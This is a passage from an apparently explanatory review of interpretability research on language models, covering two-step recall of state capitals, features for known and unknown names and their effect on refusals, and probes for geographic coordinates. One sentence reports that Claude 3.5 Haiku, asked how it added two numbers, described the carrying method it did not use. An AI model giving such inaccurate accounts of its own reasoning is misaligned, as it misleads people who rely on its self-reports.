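*ADAG*, by the same team (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates this step. It groups neurons by which input tokens caused them to activate and which output tokens they promoted. Language models then write a label for each group and score it by the correlation between what the label predicts and what was measured. On eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas question, a language model's labels predicted the input tokens about as well as an expert's labels did (0.77 against 0.78), and predicted the output tokens better (0.81 against 0.65).

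ADAG sorted the neurons for all 50 questions into 64 groups, and the researchers set each group to zero in turn. Before any change, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing most other groups had little effect.

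"Austin" was still the most likely answer when the "Dallas Texas" group was turned off. Other neurons must have carried enough information to favour it, perhaps through a shortcut or because they also represented Texas. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the group combines the city and the state.

Two other teams automated the grouping of features in Gemma 2 2B. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked GPT-5 mini to group the features from their descriptions. They tried this on 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step in 97 graphs. It missed the relevant features in two of the other three, and the third had no such features after pruning.

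The 97% should be interpreted cautiously because GPT-5 mini also saw the question and Gemma's three most likely answers. It could have inferred a Texas group from these and then selected features to fit it. Patel and colleagues therefore tested the groups on Gemma. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. The same happened on questions Gemma had answered incorrectly, so a model can represent the right state and use it but still give the wrong capital.

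They also compared the method with human annotations of 15 graphs. A language model read the description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for the automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 22% for random groups. Annotating a graph automatically cost 3 to 61 cents, while a person needs one to two hours. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

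Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the swap test on a much larger scale. Their program tests each feature on four or five related prompts and groups features by fixed rules, based on where they are most active. Using one question for each of the 50 states, they tried all 2,450 ordered pairs, suppressing features from one question and amplifying those from the other. The answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they chose features only for their influence in the graph. When the target was Austin, for which human labels exist, swaps using the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states and swaps using the human groups worked for 38.

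These swaps are less specific than the one in Haiku. Birardi and Paulo could replace the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and they counted a pair as a success if any of the seven options worked. When a swap failed at the default strength, they also searched for a better strength. If replacing the features for "Austin" with those for "Sacramento" produces "Sacramento", we learn little about whether the model used the state as an intermediate step. The best option varied, mostly with the target state, and replacing all three kinds of feature was best for only 15% of pairs. The intermediate step may therefore matter more for some states than for others, even when the question has the same form.

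### Which route decided the answer

Haiku may reach "Austin" by both the two-step route and the shortcut, though a person who asks how it decided probably expects to hear about only one. Lindsey and colleagues don't choose between them, and they found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, features for Jordan promote "basketball", and so does a general route that the word "sport" triggers.

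One way to choose between the routes is to credit the one whose removal would change the answer, but the graph alone does not identify it. In the invented cases below, each route increases the lead of "Austin" over its closest rival, measured in logits, and everything else in the model reduces it. The model answers "Austin" if the resulting lead is positive.

| Case | Two-step route | Shortcut | Everything else | Lead of "Austin" | Lead without the shortcut | Lead without the two-step route |
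|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two-step route is necessary | 5 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Either route is enough | 5 | 4 | −2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Both routes are necessary | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

An attribution graph would show two positive routes in every row. If only the two-step route is necessary, it makes sense to say that the model reached its answer by working out the state. If either route is enough, this test finds neither necessary, just as ablation misses two features that can replace each other. Ameisen and colleagues object to necessity as a general standard because a mechanism can be worth identifying even if others would have produced the same answer without it.

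We don't know which row describes Haiku. To find out, an experiment would have to remove the direct connection from Dallas to Austin while leaving the one from Dallas to Texas intact. None of these experiments did that, and inhibiting the Dallas features weakens both routes. In Llama, "Austin" still had a probability of 52.7% without the "Dallas Texas" group, which suggests some redundancy in that model.

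Part of the disagreement disappears if we compare the answer with a baseline answer, as attribution does. Llama answered "Austin" rather than "Texas" because of the neurons that promote capitals; when the researchers removed them, it answered "Texas". It answered "Austin" rather than "Oklahoma" largely because of the neurons for Dallas and Texas. Both can be true, but the two-step route and the shortcut are still competing explanations of why Llama answered "Austin" rather than the capital of another state.

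Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue against expecting a single route to an answer. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes on a shared table, add their own and leave, and the last group must deliver one verdict. Some notes are expert and others superficial, and no juror is in charge. The table represents the residual stream, and each day's jurors represent a layer.

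They interpret the routes from Dallas to Austin as several pathways within one circuit, and contrast this with cases in which a model has several circuits that could each do the whole task. Their main example is *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, while discouraging the reuse of connections. The searches found several sufficient circuits with little overlap, and no single connection was necessary.

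Queloz and Beckmann draw two warnings from this. First, if a known reliable circuit plays no part in a correct answer, researchers cannot conclude that the answer was a guess, because another reliable circuit may have produced it. Second, finding a crude rule of thumb does not show that a model lacks understanding. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. When asked how it did this, Haiku describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so asking the model is not a reliable way to identify the route either.

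Queloz and Beckmann propose asking whether a model's answer came from "sound circuitry", meaning features and connections that match the relevant structure of the subject well enough to give correct answers over some range of cases. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case activates such circuitry, and the circuitry is applied correctly and controls the output. Sound circuitry can consist of several pathways that work only in combination. They also separate the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the circuitry governs what the model does.

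This account fits the Dallas case in some ways. It allows for a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, and it explains why the difference between them matters. The direct link gives the right answer to this question, but it is shallow because it doesn't help with the many other questions about Texas that a route through Texas can help answer.

The account is less helpful for working out which route produced the answer. It requires that sound circuitry control the output, which rules out cases where unsound mechanisms outweigh it, but in the Dallas case both routes promote the same answer. If either would have been enough, it is unclear whether the more general route controlled the output. Queloz and Beckmann are mainly concerned with when to trust a model, and for that purpose the distinction may not matter, as long as the model keeps answering similar questions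 correctly.

Questions for which the two routes lead to different answers would be more informative. If the prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, a route through Texas leads to Houston, while a direct link from Dallas would still favour Austin to the extent that the link doesn't depend on the word "capital". If the model answers "Houston", and swapping Texas for California changes the answer to "Los Angeles", the route through the state outweighed the direct link on that question. This would make it more plausible, but not prove, that the same route matters when the question is about the capital, because the model may rely on the direct link only where it gives the right answer.

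## People: recognising a name and recalling facts about it

When Sonnet answered "Sacramento" to the question about Kobe Bryant, a feature for Bryant was among the five with the largest effects. A feature named after a person could be any of three things:

- a response to the person's name
- a store of facts about the person, such as a team or a birthplace
- a signal that the model knows the person, meaning that it can answer questions about them correctly

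At any token, a single feature is only a direction and a number, so it cannot hold facts the way a database entry does. The facts have to come from the weights of the layers that read and write such directions. On the Bryant prompt, the Lakers, Los Angeles and California had their own features by the middle of the model, so the Bryant feature seems to have identified the person while other features represented the facts. A signal that the model can answer questions about someone would be different from both, because it would be active for any such person, including Bryant and Feynman, but not for an invented name.

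### Features for individuals and countries

In their mid-sized SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Rosalind Franklin, Amelia Earhart and other famous people. In the largest, they found features for countries including Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. They report that the person features are active on the person's name, descriptions of the person and relevant history. Many of the country features are also active on descriptions of the country.

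The top passages fit this. One for Earhart is about a woman who disappeared in 1937 while trying to fly around the world, and the excerpt doesn't name her. One for Franklin mentions the X-ray image that led to a molecular discovery, and another is about why she never received a Nobel Prize. Those for Rwanda mention its ruler, Paul Kagame, and its exports of the ore coltan.

These features are therefore unlikely to be responding only to a string of letters, as the coffee feature did when it was active on "coffin". But most of the passages also contain the name, and attention can make a feature active on a description because the name came shortly before. A stricter test would use texts that identify Franklin without naming her. Templeton and colleagues rated the specificity of four features in detail, but none of the four was for a person or a country. For Feynman, Thatcher, Franklin and Rwanda,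 the evidence supports only the claim that the feature is active on relevant text. The evidence for the Bryant feature is stronger, because on two prompts it was among the features whose ablation most affected Sonnet's preference for the expected answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that a model recognises a name. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and prompted Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B to complete facts about each entity, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses put some entities in the wrong group.

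Next they recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name, and gave every feature two scores:

known score = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

unknown score = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.75. To find features that work for every type of entity, the researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked features by the lowest of the four. A feature with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would therefore rank below one with 0.5 for each type. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

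In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers. The top known feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both also respond to kinds of names not used to select them. The known feature, for example, responds to companies and landmarks.

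As a further check, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, on which they repeated the study. The known feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in the Gemma models the unknown feature was inactive on nearly half of the new songs, so its inactivity does not show that the model knows a name.

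Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation, on ordinary web text, between the features' activations and the probability the model had given to the token. For the known feature in Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the features respond to how predictable a token is. That explanation was plausible because "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael", while the pieces of an unfamiliar surname are hard to predict.

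The correlation of 0.067 is less reassuring than it looks, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat the feature as either on or off, that correlation means the tokens that activate it are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, so predictability is a worse explanation for that one.

### Steering towards refusal and invention

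Developers train chat models to decline some questions they cannot answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the known and unknown features affect this, using 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. For comparison, they steered with ten random features in the same layer and at the same strength. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known feature lowered the refusal rate slightly, and the model made up an answer about a player called Wilson Brown, who does not exist.

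Ferrando and colleagues found the features with SAEs trained on the base model, before its chat training. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing recognition signal, which would explain why features from the base model affect refusals.

The steering was strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and its effect can be uneven. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born in Berlin. It began to refuse at a strength of 200, roughly the length of the residual stream vector. At 500, within the range used for the main results, it described him as a professional soccer player instead of refusing.

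To test whether refusals normally depend on the unknown feature's direction, the researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. If w is a vector that one of these matrices can write and d is the feature's direction, with length 1, the new vector is:

w′ = w − (w · d) d

After this change, no part of the model can write along d at any token or in any layer. Refusals fell sharply, so the direction matters to the model's ordinary refusals. But the change also removes whatever other features write along d, so the result doesn't show that the unknown feature's activation on the name caused the refusals.

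The effects on refusal were weaker in the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the known feature did not reduce refusals.

### How recognising a name affects recall

Ferrando and colleagues also traced how Gemma 2 recalls a fact. An attention layer has several heads, which can read from different earlier positions. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads read from that token and pass facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

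The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known feature increased it. The researchers compared each effect, averaged over later heads, with the effects of ten random features. The table gives the number of comparisons with a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Known feature raised attention more | Unknown feature lowered attention more |
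|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

For the Gemma models, these tests used at most a quarter of the strength used for refusals, so they are better evidence about normal processing. The poor result in Gemma 2 9B may be due to the choice of feature, since the second-ranked unknown feature passed nine of the ten comparisons.

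If this account is right, recognition and recall are separate but connected. The known feature contains no information about Leonard's teams, but it affects how much information the later heads extract from his name. Steering with the unknown feature could therefore cause a refusal both directly and by making the facts harder to retrieve.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. Haiku apologised and replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. When the researchers gave it the same question as plain text to continue, without the conversation format, it answered "Pickleball".

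In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the refusal. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also promote refusal. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

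The researchers then turned up the known-answer features in Haiku itself on the Batkin prompt, and it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is more informative because the features were naturally active on that prompt, so the changed answers support the claim that Haiku used them there.

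Contrary to one prediction, turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku refuse, although steering with the unknown feature had made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer about a famous player. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' natural activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

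### A familiar name without the facts

A mechanism like this can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact it is asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

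Some of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually refused to answer. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson, and turning them on made Haiku invent a paper.

To illustrate the failure with invented numbers, suppose that the default contributes 3 to the "can't answer" features and that Haiku refuses if the total is above zero. If the known-entity features subtract 5 for Jordan, 3.5 for Karpathy and nothing for Batson, the totals are −2, −0.5 and 3, so Haiku refuses only the question about Batson. The total for Karpathy doesn't depend on whether Haiku can name one of his papers, so Haiku answers even if it can't.

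The original study of Gemma could not easily have detected this problem. Its known entities were ones about which the model got several facts right, and these are probably also the ones that appear most often in the training data. The researchers dropped the entities in between, which removed many of the cases where a name's familiarity might not match how much the model can recall about it. A feature that tracks only familiarity could score well on the remaining names.

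Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the two separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Linear probes on the models' internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. A strict judge then checked five answers about each famous athlete and counted the athlete only if all five were correct:

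| Model size | Famous athletes with fully correct answers (of 42) | Same, with a more lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict judge also failed some answers only because they were cut off, so the lenient figures may be fairer. By either standard, the smallest model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones but got most of the facts wrong. Recognition seems to need much less training or capacity than recall. The four models refused only twice in 2,520 answers, so a familiarity signal can be easy to decode from a model that hardly ever declines to answer.

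A signal that predicts errors would have to measure something closer to the missing fact. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model. They excluded questions the model refused and searched for features whose activation just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature had an AUROC of 73.2%, meaning that it ranks a random wrong answer and a random right one correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or unknown, such as the cause of a fire under investigation. The result excludes basketball players because the model refused almost all questions about them. The correlation is modest and does not show that the model uses the feature.

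### Later replications and failures

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a stronger effect on refusals in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, than the original study did. Brzezinka subtracted the model's average vector on obscure and invented athletes from its average on famous ones to get a familiarity direction. This direction should pick up the same signal as an SAE feature, if there is one, although it is not an SAE feature itself. Before steering, Gemma refused 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% of those about the others. Steering away from familiarity raised refusals about famous athletes to 100%, while steering towards it lowered refusals about the others to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies.

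The pushes were also smaller than those in the original study. By Brzezinka's formula, the push that ended refusals was about 13% of the length of the residual stream vector, and the one that made the model refuse every time was about 39%. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal in Polish, the language of the test, and mostly ruined the text. But the experiment covered only athletes, and it applied the push at every token, including those of the answer.

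Other models seem to encode whether a name is familiar, but this does not lead them to refuse. In the same study, probes separated real names from invented ones in large models from three other families, Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, yet none of the three refused once in 1,600 answers. Part of the probes' success may come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. Gemma 4 refused 52–64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities, so its refusals depend on the type of question as well as on familiarity.

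Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, also tested whether a model has one general signal for being able to answer a question. They selected SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They then tested these features on a short text that mentions either the actor Gerard Butler or an unknown Tania Scott and asks for the person's age. A few of the features from a later layer also worked on such celebrity questions. Nearly all of those from an earlier layer failed, although other features in that layer did well. Recognising a celebrity and finding an answer in a passage therefore seem to rely at least partly on different features, and a label such as "the model can answer" would be too broad for either set.

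In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) questions what a count of refusals measures. Steering Qwen3 1.7B along one internal direction could make every answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third became real refusals, and the rest went on to give content anyway. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its internal activity, produced real refusals at the same rate. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer opens rather than the knowledge behind it.

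Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their figure of almost 100% could include some answers that only began as refusals. This problem is probably smaller in Gemma 2 2B, the model they used. Kazei found that 87% of the refusal openings produced by steering that model became full refusals when the added vector was longer than the residual stream vector, though only 30–40% did with weaker steering.

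Qwen's natural refusals also had little to do with missing knowledge in general. All 147 were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly every such question named a year. Qwen got about two-thirds of 153 questions about obscure earlier facts wrong, but never refused one. Kazei also searched for a feature that marks an invented answer, and none stood out. This suggests that the model may simply make up an answer when nothing stops it, which fits the account of Haiku.

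In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on the Gemma 2 features, trained linear probes to flag unsupported names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and compares their meanings. Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, so they may partly detect patterns in invented text rather than gaps in the writing model's knowledge. The results are strong evidence that probes can decode whether a detail is invented, but not that the model uses this information.

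### Whether models use the signal without intervention

The steering results leave little doubt that a familiarity signal can affect refusals in several models, but it is less clear whether it normally does. The famous athletes that Gemma 4 refused to describe were mostly those with lower familiarity scores (AUROC 0.91 when measured with a probe), as we would expect if the model used the signal. But among obscure and invented athletes, the score in the middle layers hardly predicted which questions the model would refuse, even though steering in those layers had a large effect. Brzezinka points out that to show the model normally uses the signal, researchers would need to intervene only on the prompt and test on new names, or show that a name's effect passes through the signal.

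The best evidence that a model uses these features when it answers normally comes from the Jordan and Karpathy prompts in Haiku, where suppressing features that were already active changed the answer. The graphs also trace part of the path from a name to a refusal or an answer. But they cover only a handful of prompts, and the failed prediction about unfamiliar names shows that the path is incomplete. In the models that never refuse, the signal might still affect how much information attention heads in later layers take from a name, as it seems to in Gemma 2.

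One way to separate these roles would be to ablate the known-entity feature only at the name, for many people the model can describe correctly, and test the model both when it is free to refuse and when it is forced to answer. If it refused more often when free to do so but still got the facts right when forced, the feature would mainly control whether the model answers. If its forced answers became less accurate, the feature would also be part of how the model recalls the facts.

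## Places: a readable map that the model may not consult

A linear probe can estimate a city's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the city's name. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took this as evidence that models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

A latitude direction would give every place a value, low for Cape Town and high for Oslo, unlike the place features in earlier sections. Sonnet's feature for Rwanda, for example, is active on text about Rwanda, but its activation doesn't indicate how far Rwanda is from Kenya. A model could also have many facts about a place, such as its country or language, without having anything like a map.

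### Reading coordinates from place names

In 2021, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* tested probes of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, small enough to find the right continent but not much more. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, did about as well.

Gurnee and Tegmark used larger models, Llama-2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings. They ran each name through the model, took the residual stream at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They scored it on places it had not been trained on:

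R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Linear probes had an R² of 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average position and 1 is perfect. For places within New York City, R² was only 0.22 to 0.36. Nonlinear probes did little better, and asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

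Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered meaningful chronological and geographic order from commercial embedding models without training a probe. They embedded pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between the paired vectors to get an axis, and ranked other texts by their cosine similarity to it. They could not see or change anything inside the models, so the result supports only the claim that the information is decodable.

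### How much geography is in word statistics

Text can reveal where places are without mentioning coordinates. Copenhagen and Malmö, for example, often appear together because a bridge connects them. A method that only tracks which words occur together could use enough such associations to learn roughly which cities are neighbours.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this on the places Gurnee and Tegmark used. He replaced Llama's activity with fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in each name, and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. These vectors contain some odd clues to location. Names of places farther east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther west are closer to the names of American universities. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which can distinguish places that share a name, reached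 an R² of 0.79. Llama-2 7B reached about 0.9 on the same places, and its median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors.

Llama is clearly better, but Gurnee and Tegmark themselves note that a probe might reach a high R² even if the model has no map. If a model had only a separate feature for each country, a probe could multiply each feature by its country's latitude and add up the results. The probe would then place every city at the centre of its country, and the geography would come from the probe's training data.

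Barenholtz calculated that placing each location at the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama probe. He also replaced Llama's individual predictions with their average for each country. This raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though it discards all differences between places in the same country. An R² near 0.9 on a world map is therefore weak evidence that a model represents where a place is within its country.

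Llama's activity does contain some information about where places are within a country. When Barenholtz removed everything in that activity that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

Another check is to leave a whole region out of the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than the place itself. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guesses. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and every method, including the Llama probe, did worse than guessing the average position. These results are compatible because the missing countries in the first test ended up in the right direction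 from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance, an error that R² penalises heavily. Gurnee and Tegmark call their result weak evidence for real coordinates, since a hierarchy of features for regions could also produce it.

### A map from an untrained network

A probe can also find a map in an untrained network. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) gave such a network input features that correlate with location, and a linear probe on its last layer recovered the coordinates of places outside the probe's training data. The input already contained the geographic information, and the random weights did not destroy it. As with SAE features, researchers therefore need to compare the trained network with a random one.

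*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) includes this control in a study of taxi routes through Manhattan. The network has the 48-layer architecture of GPT-2 XL, but it is not a language model in the usual sense. It was trained only on random routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW", and it predicts the next turn.

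For each intersection, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the times the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. They fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude to 80% of these features and tested it on the rest. R² was 0.988 for both coordinates. For a model with random weights, it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

About half of the variance was therefore readable without training, probably because random weights still mix the tokens of a route into the network's vectors, and routes through neighbouring intersections often share starting points and destinations. Training still made a large difference, but Beckmann and colleagues write that they "do not show causal exploitation of this encoded spatial structure". The similarity between intersection features also depends more on which turns are legal than on location. When the researchers sorted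 the features into clusters, these matched the sets of legal turns much better than they matched areas of the map (0.57 against 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

The researchers do have causal evidence for two other signals, the first of which is the intersection features. When the taxi reached an intersection next to its destination, they subtracted that intersection's feature and added the feature of another intersection, from which a different turn leads to the destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersection features and 0% without an edit.

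The second is a "goal compass", which represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. To find it, the researchers sorted moments from the training routes into 16 groups by this direction, θ, and calculated the average vector μ of each group. They then built two axes:

v₁ = Σ cos(θ) μ and v₂ = Σ sin(θ) μ, summed over the 16 groups

The position of a residual stream vector along these axes gives an angle that was typically within about 18 degrees of the true direction. When the researchers removed both axes from the residual stream, the share of taxis that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of moves were still legal. Removing two random axes made no difference.

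This experiment removed a signal that the network had produced by itself, so it is evidence that the network uses the compass. There is no such evidence for the coordinates. The network may well use them, because finding the direction to a destination seems to require something like the positions of both points. But Beckmann and colleagues did not trace how the network computes the compass, and the R² of 0.988 would be the same whether or not the network used the coordinates to do so.

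### Moving a city along the probe's direction

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that Llama-2 7B uses the map by finding neurons whose weights resemble the probe's directions. They set two of these "space neurons" to zero, one at a time, and checked which words in Wikipedia articles the model then predicted much worse. For one neuron, the ten worst cases were nearly all related to climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For the other, several were the word "Europe". In a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been.

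This is evidence that the model uses these neurons on ordinary text, but it doesn't show what they represent. Climate depends on latitude, but a neuron for the tropics would produce the same errors, and predicting "Europe" requires knowing the continent rather than the coordinates. Lists of the ten worst cases are also weak evidence of a neuron's typical effect.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to estimate coordinates from the internal activity of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then changed the model's activity on a city's name step by step to move the probe's estimate. In one test, they trained a separate classifier to predict the city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the estimate for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China,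 but not by enough to change the country it predicted.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-Neo directly which country a city is in. Moving the probe's estimate closer to the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero. They suggest that better location information could hardly help because the model was already near the limit of what it could do. That is possible, but the large drop is not good evidence that the model uses a map either. Moving a vector eighty steps away from the right answer can damage it in many ways, and the researchers did not report the effect of random changes of the same size for this test.

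There is a more basic problem, which follows from the objection about country features. As an invented example, suppose a model has no representation of longitude, only perpendicular features of length 1 for Chile, France and Japan. A probe trained to predict longitude would learn roughly this direction:

w = −70 × Chile + 2 × France + 138 × Japan

For a Japanese city, only the Japan feature is active, at strength 1, and the probe correctly gives 138 degrees east. A researcher then moves the city west by subtracting 0.005w, which lowers the Japan feature to 0.31 and raises the Chile feature to 0.35. If later layers choose the country with the strongest feature, the answer changes from Japan to Chile. The experiment seems to show that the model uses longitude, although the model has no longitude feature.

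Questions about countries therefore cannot separate the two explanations. A more useful test would ask the model which of two cities in the same country is farther west, then shift its representation of one city along the probe's direction and ask again. This would separate the explanations if the answer reversed while the model still gave the right country for both cities.

### Changing one fact about a city

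Other researchers have tested whether they can change a single fact about a city. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for this, with six attributes for each city: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Suppose the aim is to change the continent of Paris. The researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the part of its activity that supposedly represents the continent, and insert it while the model processes a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. Each method gets two scores:

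cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the other city's value

isolation = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same

The overall score is the average of the isolation and cause scores. An edit that does nothing scores 100% on isolation and 0% on cause, so it gets 50% overall.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2 7B. The table shows how an SAE and the best method performed on cities not used for training. The best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that learns to change one attribute and leave the others alone.

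| Attribute to change | SAE: cause | SAE: isolation | Best method: cause | Best method: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0% | 40.4% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Continent | 15.2% | 82.5% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Language | 5.0% | 91.8% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Latitude | 17.4% | 92.1% | 47.6% | 91.4% |
| Longitude | 21.2% | 93.3% | 46.0% | 93.1% |

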